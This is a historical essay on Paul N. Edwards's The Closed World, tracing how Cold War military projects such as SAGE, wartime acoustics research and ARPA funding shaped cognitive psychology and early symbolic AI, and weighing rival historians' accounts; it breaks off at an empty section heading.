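# Paul N. Edwards's history of artificial intelligence and cognitive science in The Closed World

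## The book's argument and its main terms

*The Closed World* (1996), by the historian of technology Paul N. Edwards, is a history of computing in Cold War America. Edwards argues that military projects of the Second World War and the Cold War shaped the development of the digital computer, and that the computer in turn sustained the way American leaders thought about the Cold War. He also argues that psychologists and the first researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) came to model the mind on the computer partly because of military work.

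According to Edwards's *Curriculum Vitae*, he took a degree in language and mind at Wesleyan University in 1980 and a doctorate in 1988 from the History of Consciousness program at the University of California, Santa Cruz. In *A Vast Machine*, an essay on his later book about climate models, Edwards (2011) recalled those years as "a very scary time", with the risk of nuclear war higher than at any point since the Cuban missile crisis. His dissertation was about the computer's role in the American side of the Cold War. He developed it into *The Closed World* over the next eight years, while teaching at Cornell and Stanford. He was already interested in psychology by 1985, when he wrote a working paper titled "Technologies of the Mind: Computers, Power, Psychology, and World War II".

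The first four of the ten chapters of *The Closed World* concern computers, air defense and military strategy. Chapters 5 to 8, about 130 pages by the contents list, cover mind and AI: an interlude on metaphor, a chapter on psychology in the Second World War, one on noise and communication, and one on the making of AI. Chapter 9 covers the politics of computing in the 1980s. Readers of chapters 5 to 8 need a rough idea of three schools. Behaviorists, who dominated American psychology before the war, studied only measurable stimuli and responses and left out inner mental processes. Cyberneticians, who founded a postwar science of control and communication in animals and machines, explained purposeful behavior by feedback, in which a system uses the results of its own actions to correct its course. Researchers in symbolic AI, the field's early approach, tried to reproduce thinking by programming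 explicit symbols and rules for handling them.

### Tools, metaphors and icons

Edwards argues that computers were tools, metaphors and political icons at once, and that a historian who studies only the tools will misunderstand even the tools. Talbott (1997), the editor of a newsletter on technology and responsibility, noted with approval that Edwards set out to write neither a history of machines nor a history of ideas.

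Edwards's best short illustration is SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network of computer centers that the US Air Force built to defend the country against Soviet bombers. Each center tracked every aircraft in its sector, sorted friend from foe and sent interception coordinates to fighter pilots. According to Edwards in *Eindämmung*, a German summary of the book's argument, all 23 sectors were running by 1961, at a cost of between $5 billion and $12 billion. An enemy could easily have disrupted SAGE, and it was obsolete by the time it was complete. But it also gave the public "an impression of active defense", a phrase of Edwards's that the historian Rosenzweig (1998) quotes in *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers*, and this eased some of the helplessness people felt about nuclear war. It also presented the world as something that an officer at a screen could manage. Air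 Force planners went on to use SAGE as the pattern for at least 25 other command systems, which is hard to explain by its performance alone.

Edwards takes the term "discourse" from the French philosopher Michel Foucault and uses it to mean a body of language, techniques, machines and practices that support one another. In *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace*, Edwards (1995) insists that the discourses he studies are "not purely intellectual or linguistic phenomena". Much of the argument in *The Closed World* depends on the reader accepting this broad sense of the term.

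### The closed world

Closed-world discourse is the Cold War language, technology and practice that treated the globe as one bounded system for computers to monitor and control. Edwards starts from containment, the policy President Truman announced in 1947 of supporting anti-communist forces everywhere, because the word itself suggests a container. He finds the world closed in three ways. American leaders saw the capitalist countries as a ring around a secretive communist bloc, wanted a shield around the capitalist countries, and treated the whole earth as the site of a single struggle that included every local war. Edwards named his first chapter "We Defend Every Place" after General Douglas MacArthur, who urged that policy on the Senate in 1951.

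The phrase "closed world" comes from Shakespeare criticism. In 1968 the critic Sherman Hawkins used it for plays set in one walled place, such as a castle or a city, where the action consists of attempts to break in or get out and the typical plot is a siege. *Hamlet* is the tragic example. Edwards says the alternative is what Northrop Frye called the green world, rather than an open world. The green world is a forest or meadow like those of *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, where people move freely and where magic and nature override law and calculation. The closed world of politics also has no outside. In a definition that Talbott quotes from the book, every thought and action within it leads back to "a central struggle".

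Edwards opens the book with Operation Igloo White, which the US Air Force ran from 1967 to 1972, at a cost of nearly $1 billion a year, to stop supplies from moving down the Ho Chi Minh Trail through southern Laos to communist forces in South Vietnam. The Air Force scattered thousands of sensors along the trail, disguised as twigs, jungle plants and animal droppings, that could detect engine noise, body heat and the smell of urine. A signal appeared as a moving white "worm" on a map grid at a windowless center in Thailand. Computers there calculated the worm's speed and direction, the center radioed coordinates to F-4 jets, and the jets' computers steered them to the right square of the grid. The center could also release the bombs. This normally took no more than five minutes, and usually no American saw the target.

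Air Force officials said that the operation had destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. In 1971 a Senate report pointed out that the number of trucks they claimed to have destroyed the previous year greatly exceeded the number the embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. Reconnaissance planes rarely found the wrecks by day. The guerrillas had learned to fool the sensors with tape recordings of trucks and with bags of urine. In 1972 they mounted a major offensive with tanks and artillery, the heavy equipment that more than four years of bombing should have stopped. By then the United States had lost three to four hundred aircraft in the operation, which had also made refugees of 13,000 civilians.

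Igloo White was a closed world, and not simply a failure, because its mistakes could not show up inside the system. When a decoy set off a sensor, the Air Force bombed empty jungle and counted the strike as a success, so the enemy's successful tricks improved the American statistics. Even if the totals had been accurate, the strikes would have cost far more than what they destroyed. Rosenzweig puts the cost at $100,000 for trucks and cargo worth a few thousand. Igloo White is good evidence that computerized command could cut its users off from the war they were fighting, but it has little to do with theories of the mind, for which Edwards needs another term.

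### Cyborg discourse and Turing's two predictions

Cyborg discourse is the language, techniques and practices that treat both human minds and computers as information machines. Closed-world discourse concerns the computer's power as an instrument of analysis and control, while cyborg discourse concerns the computer's likeness to a mind and what people come to believe about themselves when they make the comparison. Edwards calls this a matter of "subjectivity", meaning how people understand and experience themselves. The two discourses meet in AI, where researchers constructed minds as "miniature closed worlds", as Edwards puts it in a passage Talbott quotes.

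Edwards finds the change predicted in a 1950 paper by Alan Turing, the British mathematician who founded the theory of digital computation. Turing proposed an imitation game, in which a questioner at a terminal tries to tell a computer from a person by interrogating both. He predicted that within fifty years computers would play it so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but expected that by the end of the century usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

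Edwards considers the prediction about speech in many ways the more profound, and thinks that it came true. It does not depend on how well machines perform, since people could begin to describe computers as thinkers, and themselves as computers, while the machines were still feeble. Edwards points out that the popular press was calling computers "giant brains" even in Turing's day. By the late 1980s "expert systems" and "smart weapons" were everyday terms. Some of this evidence is weak, since an officer who talks of a smart bomb need not believe that it thinks. The hackers whom the sociologist Sherry Turkle studied are better support, because they described computers as selves with thoughts and desires, and their own minds as a kind of computer.

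Edwards took the word "cyborg", for a being that is part organism and part machine, from Donna Haraway, with whom he studied at Santa Cruz. Haraway's *Cyborg manifesto* described the relation between organism and machine in Western science and politics as a "border war", and argued for taking both pleasure in the confusion of the boundary and responsibility for where it is drawn. Edwards titled a 1986 article on AI "Border Wars", but he takes less pleasure in the confusion than Haraway does. The cyborgs in his history come mostly from weapons projects, and he worries that people will enter an artificial world they cannot or will not leave.

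### How a metaphor directs research

Edwards also draws on Turkle and the linguist George Lakoff for their ideas about metaphor. Turkle (1980), in *Computer as Rorschach*, compared computing with psychoanalysis. People who do not believe in psychoanalysis still think about their pasts and their problems in terms of repression and the unconscious, because these technical ideas have entered everyday use. She expected the language of computing to spread similarly, because it describes processes that, at least on the surface, resemble those of a mind. Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) that metaphors organize ordinary thought rather than merely decorate it. For example, English speakers treat an argument as a war, so they attack positions and defend claims.

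In a science the effect can be stronger, because a metaphor also suggests research questions. A psychologist who thinks of memory as a computer's store will ask how many items it holds, in what code, how long they last and how a search finds them. A strict behaviorist had no reason to ask these questions. Each one suggests an experiment, and the number it yields makes the metaphor seem more like a literal description. The metaphor also draws attention away from whatever has no counterpart in a computer, such as a body or a mood.

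Sponsors may also have reasons to prefer one metaphor to another. Engineers who fit a human gunner into an automatic anti-aircraft system need to describe the gunner in the same terms as the rest of the equipment. Edwards argues that this need, which arose in many wartime projects, was one source of the computer metaphor in psychology.

### Discourse and cause

Edwards writes of "strong, concrete connections" between the closed world of American power and the microworlds of AI. The control room in Thailand and an AI program that moved toy blocks around a simulated table both dealt with a small, simplified world inside a computer. That likeness alone doesn't establish the connections, since both might have an older source, and placing the two in one discourse doesn't show that either caused the other. Talbott, who admired the book, suggests an older source in the self-contained, abstract systems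 that mathematicians and logicians built well before the Cold War. He thinks people were already living inside such abstractions before SAGE put them on a screen.

Rosenzweig called the book "sometimes brilliant" but complained that Edwards never makes clear how computing would look without Cold War money: "Would we have analog computers on our desks—or none at all?" He also thought Edwards had neglected the antiwar movement and the counterculture. For example, the Defense Department's research agency paid for the AI laboratory at MIT, where hackers believed in the free sharing of information and one programmer worked to undermine the use of passwords. This seems to me a real obstacle to many theories of military influence. If the same budget supported people with opposite ideals, the budget alone did not determine what they thought. Flood (1997), reviewing the book for the computer trade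 press, recommended the history but said readers could "take or leave" the larger picture of identity and discourse.

Edwards traced origins by following citations. Monea and Edwards (2016), in *An Archive for the Future*, discuss the method in an interview. Edwards would take a recent publication, look up the works it cited, then look up the works those cited. This led him to the psychologist George Miller and the wartime Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory at Harvard. His interest in causes may seem surprising given his background in literary theory. Edwards (1994), in *Hyper Text and Hypertension*, explains Roland Barthes's view that anyone who looks for the sources and influences of a text is satisfying a "myth of filiation", and a historian who accepted this view completely would have no justification for tracing origins.

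The best reply to the objection therefore begins from the wide definition of discourse. If a discourse includes budgets and laboratories, a historian can check its links one at a time by finding out who paid whom and who read whose report. Whirlwind, the MIT computer from which SAGE descended, is an example. Jay Forrester's team began it for the Navy as the controller of a flight simulator. In 1948 the Navy's research office threatened to withdraw, and the team hurriedly drafted a $2 billion, fifteen-year plan for military computing, hoping to find another sponsor. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the Air Force set up a committee on air defense, and its chairman heard of Whirlwind a month later. Edwards concludes that this saved the project. Cold War politics thus had a causal link to the computer, beyond any resemblance, because it kept the project going and gave it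 a new purpose.

The Whirlwind story cannot show whether someone else would have built a fast digital control computer a few years later. Edwards does not claim that science would have taken an entirely different course. In the interview with Monea he rejects that idea as a general rule ("Sometimes it's true, but much more often it's not"). His claim is instead about speed, direction and emphasis, which is less dramatic than the claim Rosenzweig was asking about but easier to defend. A historian who follows citations back from the ideas that succeeded will find their ancestors but may miss the rival ideas that failed. For psychology, the argument depends on whether particular people carried the model of the mind as an information machine out of particular military laboratories, and Miller is the obvious case to examine.

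## How wartime research came to treat the mind as an information processor

Edwards bases his case about psychology on two kinds of wartime work. Engineers had to fit human operators into antiaircraft systems, and psychologists had to measure how well people understood speech over noisy military radios. Edwards calls these the "first steps" toward "device-independent" theories of thought, which apply to anything that thinks, whatever it is made of.

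### Antiaircraft fire and feedback

In September 1940, with German bombers over Britain, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. A shell took up to 20 seconds to reach an airplane, so a gunner had to aim where the plane would be by then. Assuming the plane would fly straight failed as soon as the pilot swerved. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) explained why he thought swerves were partly predictable. Too sharp a turn would knock the pilot unconscious or break up the plane. The controls changed only the plane's acceleration, which took time to affect its position. A pilot under fire would tend to fall back on training.

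Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow designed the antiaircraft predictor, a machine that calculated a plane's future path from its past one. According to *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison 2003), it began each run with no data and built up statistics on one plane over some tens of seconds. Statistics from one pilot were of little use for predicting another. The calculation also made no distinction between pilot and plane. If the plane rocked from side to side every two seconds, the prediction would be the same whether the cause was a clumsy pilot, an unstable design or the wind. Officials who saw the machine found it uncanny, but its predictions never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, which made it useless to a gunner.

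Designers had to model the gunner as well as the pilot. Most fire-control systems still included a person who pointed the gun, and Wiener wrote that designers had to know this person's characteristics in order "to incorporate them mathematically into the machines they control". A gunner's reaction time could go into the same equations as the lag of a motor. Wiener and Bigelow identified feedback as the principle common to people and machines. A ship's steering engine measures the difference between where the wheel points and where the tiller is, and moves the tiller until the difference disappears. They thought that a person picking up a pencil does something similar. The person doesn't choose which muscles to contract, but the nervous system receives signals about how far the hand still has to go, and the movement reduces that distance.

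A steering engine that corrects too forcefully will overshoot, correct back, overshoot further and swing out of control. Wiener and Bigelow reasoned that if human movement depends on feedback, some patients should show the same fault. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any did, and he immediately named purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. When a patient with this tremor lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The tremor is good evidence that an idea from gunnery applied to the body, though it concerns movement rather than thought.

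Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow then generalized the idea in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They called behavior purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed to a goal, and argued that reaching a goal requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the behavior. Both a target-seeking torpedo and a cat that runs toward where a mouse is about to be fit this description. They concluded that the same "behavioristic analysis" applied to machines and living things. They called it behavioristic because they examined only inputs and outputs and left out internal structure, in which they admitted that machines and organisms differ greatly.

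As Najafi and Galison make clear, Wiener thus saw himself as extending behaviorism by giving it an account of purpose without mental states. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that Wiener's definition of purpose excluded nothing. Under it, a clock that ran for years and broke down at midnight on New Year's Eve would seem to have meant to do so. Wiener and a colleague were willing to call a weighted roulette wheel purposeful, but they answered that it is passive, while a guided missile is active. They also insisted that as objects of science humans were no different from machines, which is a clear statement of Edwards's cyborg discourse. Psychologists had already taken an interest by then. In November 1944 Edwin Boring of Harvard gave Wiener a list of 14 mental functions to reproduce with circuits.

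### The machine in the middle

From 1946 to 1953 the Josiah Macy Foundation sponsored a series of conferences at which mathematicians, engineers, physiologists, psychologists and anthropologists discussed these ideas. *Boundary Disputes* (Hayles, 1994) describes how John Stroud, of the US Naval Electronic Laboratory, spoke at the sixth conference about the antiaircraft operator, who sits between a radar set and a gun. Engineers know precisely what each device does, so they ask, in Stroud's words, "What kind of a machine have we put in the middle". A designer who looks at the operator this way needs to know only how the operator turns radar signals into movements of the gun. Edwards took the title of chapter 6 of *The Closed World*, "The Machine in the Middle", from Stroud's image.

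Frank Fremont-Smith objected that a person is never only between two machines, because the researcher who studies the operator also affects him. Stroud replied that a human being is "the most marvelous set of instruments", though a noisy and erratic one, and that engineers had to use it until something better came along. But Hayles points out that automatic devices had replaced the man in the middle in some systems as early as 1942, so engineering need alone cannot explain why scientists were still using the image of a man between two machines years later. Edwards's view that computers and weapons also served as metaphors is a better explanation.

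Participants in the conferences favored accounts of the mind that could be put into numbers, but they did not give psychologists a finished theory. Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, brought a maze-solving machine that the others called a rat. But when Alex Bavelas spoke about communication in groups, Shannon warned that he did not see "too close a connection" between that subject and the engineer's notion of information. The British physicist Donald MacKay wanted to measure information by the change a message makes in the receiver's mind, which would have kept information tied to meaning. Nobody knew how to calculate such a change, and Hayles thinks this is why engineers preferred Shannon's measure. Lawrence Kubie, a psychoanalyst, spoke at greater length than anyone else but persuaded few of the physical scientists.

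At the seventh conference, in 1950, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider spoke about how badly one can distort speech before listeners stop understanding it. Licklider, who later became an important funder of AI, had learned this in a military laboratory.

### Noise and the Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory

S. S. Stevens directed the Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory, which opened at Harvard in 1940 with federal money for war research. One of its early tasks was to find out how airplane noise affected crews. Stevens found that people in intense noise could do most mechanical tasks nearly as well as in quiet. Their main difficulty was understanding one another, and a misheard order could be fatal.

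Licklider joined the laboratory in 1942. According to the memoir *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider*, distortion and noise made radio communication with aircraft rather poor, and he studied how well people understood distorted speech. He found that words stayed intelligible when a circuit cut off the peaks of the speech wave, although the result sounded terrible. A transmitter of limited power could then amplify the rest of the wave and get more speech through the noise. George Miller, a graduate student at the laboratory, worked on the reverse problem, jamming enemy voice radio. His 1946 dissertation, on the best design for a jamming signal, was a military secret.

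Both men relied on the articulation test, which telephone engineers had developed before the war. A talker reads a list of words or syllables into a microphone, listeners at the other end write down what they hear, and the experimenter calculates the percentage they get right. The score measures the whole chain of talker, microphone, radio, headset, noise and listener. An experimenter can change one part, such as the headset or the word list, keep the rest the same, and measure the effect on the same scale. The listener becomes one more component whose performance an engineer can measure. This made psychologists useful to engineers but didn't yet give them a theory, because they could measure how often a listener erred without knowing what went on in the listener's head.

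In 1948 Shannon supplied the missing concept, a measure of information. Xiong and Proctor (2018), in *Information Processing*, a history of the tools of cognitive psychology, stress his remark that what matters about a message is that it is "selected from a set of possible messages". If there are N equally likely messages, each carries log₂ N bits of information. One of 8 equally likely words carries 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it, and one of 32 carries 5. When the messages have unequal probabilities p, the average is −Σ p log₂ p, so a source that sends one word 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time conveys only about 0.47 bits per word. The measure disregards meaning and depends on what else the sender might have said, so the same spoken word carries more information when it comes from a longer list of equally likely words.

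The theory drew on both military and civilian work. Shannon developed much of it while working on cryptography, where he compared a secret code to a noisy channel. He also credited a classified report on prediction, which Wiener wrote in 1942, as a major influence. But he took the logarithm from Ralph Hartley, who had proposed it for telegraphy and telephony in the 1920s.

Miller saw that he could use Shannon's measure to make a prediction about hearing. In 1951 he, George Heise and William Lichten published articulation tests in which they varied the number of words a listener had to choose from. The lists contained 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 256 one-syllable words, and in a further condition the talker could use any of about a thousand. The listeners knew the list in advance. At the same level of noise, they made more mistakes as the list grew longer. Their accuracy also depended on the kind of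 material. They got half the spoken digits right when the noise was 14 decibels stronger than the speech, or about 25 times its power. To get half right, they needed words in sentences to be 4 decibels weaker than the noise and nonsense syllables to be 3 decibels stronger, or about twice its power.

For the armed services, the result meant that a small standard vocabulary would help more than having operators repeat their messages, which helped only slightly. For psychology, it showed that what listeners knew about the possible words affected what they heard. A word makes the same sound whether it comes from a list of 8 or a list of 256, so the sound alone cannot explain why listeners do worse with the longer list. To count the listeners' knowledge as part of the stimulus, a behaviorist would have to stretch "stimulus" to include words that nobody had spoken.

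### From bits to chunks

Miller's most famous paper, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), applied the same measure to judgment and memory. In a typical experiment on judgment, a listener hears one tone at a time and identifies it by number. Listeners make no mistakes when there are two or three different tones, a few when there are four, and many when there are fourteen. Miller treated the listener as a communication channel and calculated how much information each answer gave about the tone. As the number of tones grew, the amount rose to about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying six tones without error, and then leveled off. Other experimenters found limits of 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for the saltiness of a solution and 3.25 for the position of a pointer on a line. Wendell Garner, who measured the limit for loudness, had also worked on communications at the Psycho-Acoustic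 Laboratory.

Miller concluded that immediate memory, unlike judgment, is limited to a roughly fixed number of "chunks", however many bits each one contains. People could repeat about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each, and about five words from a list of a thousand, which carry about 10 bits each. They therefore remembered about 9 bits in one case and 50 in the other, whereas a fixed capacity in bits would have limited them to far fewer words. A person who learns to hear 101 as "five" can fit three binary digits into one chunk. Miller's colleague Sidney Smith learned to repeat 40 binary digits in a row by grouping them this way. Miller suspected that the similar limits on judgment and memory, both near seven, were only a coincidence.

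Edwards's argument is strongest here. The engineer's measure of information failed for memory, but Miller explained the failure with another engineering idea, recoding, which happens inside the head. To explain the results, psychologists now had to say how people represent what they hear, which strict behaviorists refused to do.

In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram combined feedback and coding with the computer program. They replaced the reflex with a loop of testing and acting. A carpenter checks whether a nail is flush, hits it if it is not, and checks again. Such loops can contain smaller loops, and they compared the plan that organizes them to a program. Seven years later, Ulric Neisser's textbook defined cognition as all the processes by which sensory input is "transformed, reduced, elaborated, stored, recovered, and used". Crump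 (2021), in *Information Processing*, places this definition within the information-processing tradition.

### Rival histories of cognitive psychology

Behaviorism also had problems unrelated to radar or radio. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without a reward. When they put food at the end, the rats almost at once did as well as others that had always found food there, so they had evidently learned the maze without reinforcement. In 1951 Karl Lashley pointed out that a pianist's fingers move too fast for each movement to be a response to the feeling of the last. These results explain why psychologists became dissatisfied with behaviorism, but not why they replaced it with talk of channels, codes and programs. *The Cognitive Revolution in Psychology*, a history based on interviews, notes that psychologists considered Tolman unscientific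 for speaking of purposes and "cognitive maps", and names the theory of computation as one reason the next generation could speak of such things. Behaviorism's other problems therefore don't undermine Edwards's account of where the new vocabulary came from, but they do mean that he cannot credit the military with behaviorism's decline.

According to the same history, influence usually runs from pure to applied psychology and seldom the other way, which would count heavily against Edwards if true. Xiong and Proctor conclude instead that applied work in several disciplines gave cognitive psychology its concepts and methods. The evidence on hearing and memory supports them, since Miller used much the same tools to study jamming, then vocabulary size, then memory span. But they give equal weight to the statistical methods that psychologists adopted to analyze their experiments. Ronald Fisher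 developed many of these at an agricultural research station between the wars, so one source of the new psychology lies well outside Edwards's story.

Many accounts of the period give the leading role to the linguist Noam Chomsky, whose 1959 review of B. F. Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* denied that conditioning could explain language. Chomsky also complicates Edwards's account because he attacked the statistical model of language that Shannon had used, in which each word depends only on a limited number of words before it. English speakers can put one clause inside another without a fixed limit, and a word at the start of a sentence can still determine the form of one near the end, so no model of this kind can produce all and only the sentences of English. Miller was convinced, and within two years was publishing with Chomsky. He therefore had to give up part of what he had brought from communication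 engineering as he moved from the Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory to cognitive psychology. The Army, Navy and Air Force helped pay for Chomsky's early research at MIT, but his arguments came from logic and the mathematics of formal systems. Edwards can therefore show that Chomsky had military funding, but not much of a military influence on his ideas.

The participants seldom described the change as a product of the war. *The Cognitive Revolution in Psychology* calls it a quiet revolution that took place mostly between 1955 and 1965. Many experimenters joined it reluctantly, and they wrote of "memory" before they dared to write of "mental representation". Miller, looking back in 2003, dated the birth of cognitive science to September 11, 1956, when he, Chomsky and the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon all spoke at a symposium at MIT. In such recollections, papers and meetings get more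 attention than military contracts, and people may not think of the job they had at 25 as an intellectual influence. But Miller's early publications partly support his account. He called a 1949 article on information theory "Statistical Behavioristics", and in 1951 he still described his own bias as behavioristic. His years in a military laboratory gave him problems and methods, but did not by themselves make him a cognitive psychologist.

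The historian Bernard Geoghegan challenges Edwards's starting date. In *The Cybernetic Apparatus* (2012), he traces the enthusiasm for cybernetics to an older liberal hope that neutral communication technologies could overcome ethnic, regional and economic divisions. The Rockefeller Foundation had been funding science on this model since the 1910s. Geoghegan develops the argument in a later book, *Code*, though Hristova (2024), in *Bernard Dionysius Geoghegan, Code*, notes that it still treats the military as a significant influence. Mindell, in *Between Human and Machine*, also places the origins earlier, between the wars, but one of the four settings he studies is naval fire control, so the earlier origins may still be military.

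Wiener's recollections partly support both sides. He and Rosenblueth had met at dinners at Harvard Medical School and had wanted for years to work in the gaps between the established sciences, so the ideal of crossing disciplines came before the predictor. But Wiener wrote that in choosing the subject of their joint work "the deciding factor in this new step was the war". Najafi and Galison add that the ideas spread so fast afterward partly because thousands of engineers and scientists came home with experience of feedback systems.

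Geoghegan's main cases are the linguist Roman Jakobson and the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. The Rockefeller Foundation may well matter more than the Air Force in their cases, but neither man worked on hearing or memory, where the history is hard to explain without the wartime laboratory. The two sponsors also had people in common, such as Warren Weaver, who directed the foundation's natural sciences program and, during the war, headed the government section that supervised Wiener's predictor. In 1949 he wrote the essay that introduced Shannon's theory to general readers. Evidence of Rockefeller influence is therefore not necessarily evidence against military influence. Geoghegan's challenge leaves Edwards's account of experimental psychology mostly intact, but Edwards's account of cybernetics needs to start earlier and include Rockefeller as a second patron.

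## How military money and military problems shaped early AI

Chapter 8 of *The Closed World* turns from the psychologists who described the mind as an information processor to the researchers who tried to build one. Edwards wanted to set the history of their ideas against "a wider background of postwar practical needs, political discourses, and social networks" (quoted in Talbott). The practical needs were mostly in air defense and military command. The social network was small, and by 1963 one of its members, J. C. R. Licklider, was distributing much of the funding.

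### From model brains to symbols

Cyberneticians who wanted to explain thought usually modeled the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that a network of idealized nerve cells, each firing when enough of its inputs fire, can perform any operation of elementary logic. In 1951 Marvin Minsky, who had attended Licklider's seminar at Harvard as a student, built a machine that learned its way through a simulated maze, using 40 artificial connections between cells. George Miller had helped him get money for it from the Navy.

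The parts of Minsky's machine stood for parts of a brain, whereas the symbols in a symbolic program stand for parts of a problem, such as a chess piece, a proposition or a goal. The program stores these symbols in memory and applies rules to them. Because the rules give the same results on any machine that can follow them, a researcher can study the rules without knowing how neurons work. Agre (1997), who earned his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory, compares this with Descartes's ability to lay down rules for good reasoning without explaining how matter might carry them out. The digital computer later provided a physical way to carry out such rules.

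The drawback was that intelligence no longer had much to do with a body. Wiener's antiaircraft predictor had to follow a real plane, and its errors showed within seconds. A symbolic program receives its problem already written in symbols, so a person has already done the seeing and moving. Edwards calls this "disembodied AI".

Some reasons for the change had nothing to do with the military. John McCarthy, who named the field in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, later said he chose "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid cybernetics and arguments with Wiener. *Android Linguistics* (Donahue, 2021) traces the break to McCarthy's wish for machines that people could talk to. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the workshop with a $7,500 grant.

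Military sponsors helped spread the idea that computers handle symbols as well as numbers. In 1954 and 1956 the Office of Naval Research held symposia on "automatic programming", which at the time meant writing compilers. A compiler manipulates symbols to translate instructions from a notation convenient for people into the machine's own code.

### From RAND to the Logic Theorist

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to the same idea through air defense. In the early 1950s Newell worked at RAND, the Air Force's think tank in California, where researchers had built a copy of a radar station to study how its crew worked together. The crew monitored screens and ordered interceptors. Newell used a punched-card calculator to print maps of imaginary air traffic for them to watch. Simon, who studied how people in organizations make decisions, joined as a consultant in 1952. The maps impressed both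 men because a machine built for arithmetic was producing pictures of where things were. The crew was also a kind of information processor, whose members took in messages, applied rules and passed messages on.

They wrote their first program, the Logic Theorist, with the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw. It proved theorems in mathematical logic rather than working on a military subject. The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program took five axioms, any theorems it had already proved, and a formula to prove. It then printed a proof or reported that it had failed.

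One of its easier problems was (p → ¬p) → ¬p, which means that a statement implying its own negation is false. The program searched for an axiom of similar shape and found (p ∨ p) → p. Substituting ¬p for p gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. *Principia* defines "p → q" as "¬p ∨ q", so replacing ¬p ∨ ¬p with p → ¬p completes the proof.

When no substitution worked, the program switched to an easier problem. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form A → B and tried to prove A. To prove A → C, it looked for a known theorem A → B and tried to prove B → C. Each step could produce several new problems, so the program used rules of thumb, which Newell and Simon called heuristics, to decide which were worth pursuing. Generating every possible proof would have taken far too long.

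According to Skinner's *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (2012), graduate students first ran the program by hand at the end of 1955, using cards for the data. This showed that the program didn't depend on any particular machine. In 1956 it ran on RAND's computer, the JOHNNIAC. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*, about half of them in under a minute each, and for one it found a shorter proof than Whitehead and Russell's.

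The Air Force supplied the computer, Shaw's time and the occasion for Newell and Simon to meet. It also gave them a working example of people processing information. But the theorems came from a book published in 1910, and Simon had been writing about decisions since his studies of city government in the 1930s. Edwards's argument accounts well for how the Logic Theorist came about, but less well for its content.

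### Licklider and ARPA

Military money dominated computing well before AI had a name. Edwards cites an estimate that in 1950 the American government spent $15 million to $20 million on computer development, while industry spent less than $5 million. AI's share was small until Licklider brought large sums. When McCarthy and Minsky started a group at MIT in 1958, they got a room, a secretary, a keypunch and two programmers from a laboratory that the Army, Navy and Air Force supported jointly.

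Licklider had moved from wartime acoustics to computers partly out of frustration with his own working day. In 1957 he kept a record of his time. Rheingold (1985) reports that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time was spent getting into a position to think, for example by finding data or plotting graphs. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960) he proposed a partnership in which people would set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work in between.

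J.C.R. Licklider's idea of "man-computer symbiosis" had a military history. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, found that he had used the phrase in a 1958 report to the Air Force, which was also the main sponsor of his 1960 paper on the subject. In 1957 he had drafted a proposal called "The Truly SAGE System", for a network of "thinking centers" modeled on the SAGE air-defense network. He complained that SAGE had too many people helping the machine with jobs that its designers had failed to automate. But he told the Air Force in 1958 that machines alone would not do much military thinking for 10 to 20 years, and in his 1960 paper he allowed that it might take 500.

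In June 1961 the Pentagon assigned its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to improve command and control, the systems through which commanders follow events and issue orders. That November, a report for the agency recommended basic research on pattern perception, problem solving and decision making. Licklider took charge of ARPA's new Information Processing Techniques Office in October 1962. Of the first nine groups he funded in 1963, eight worked on time-sharing, in which a computer switches between users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. The four groups that received money for AI were Newell's at Carnegie, McCarthy's at Stanford, Minsky's at MIT and one at the System Development Corporation, a RAND offshoot that had programmed SAGE. MIT's Project MAC, which combined time-sharing with Minsky's AI work, received about $2.2 million in 1963 and around $3 million a year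 for the rest of the decade.

Military demand alone does not explain time-sharing well. The 1961 report never mentioned it. Kita points out that early time-sharing systems could not run the graphic displays that commanders needed, and that cost, the main argument for sharing a computer, mattered less in critical military systems. AI researchers wanted time-sharing because it let them test and correct a program at the keyboard instead of waiting hours for a printout. Licklider insisted on it despite the weak military case. When Douglas Engelbart, who worked on interactive computing near Stanford, asked for his own machine, Licklider told him to connect a display to a time-shared one in Santa Monica, and Engelbart lost most of a year. ARPA's office could be quite directive, but the vision Licklider imposed was largely his own.

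Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, credits bold promises with much of ARPA's interest in AI. In 1957 Simon and Newell told an audience of operations researchers that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Such promises may have helped, but Licklider made a far more modest case in a 1964 paper. He wrote that AI researchers were working on problems that "happen to be relevant and basic" to military information processing, and he did not promise an automated commander.

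### Mutual orientation

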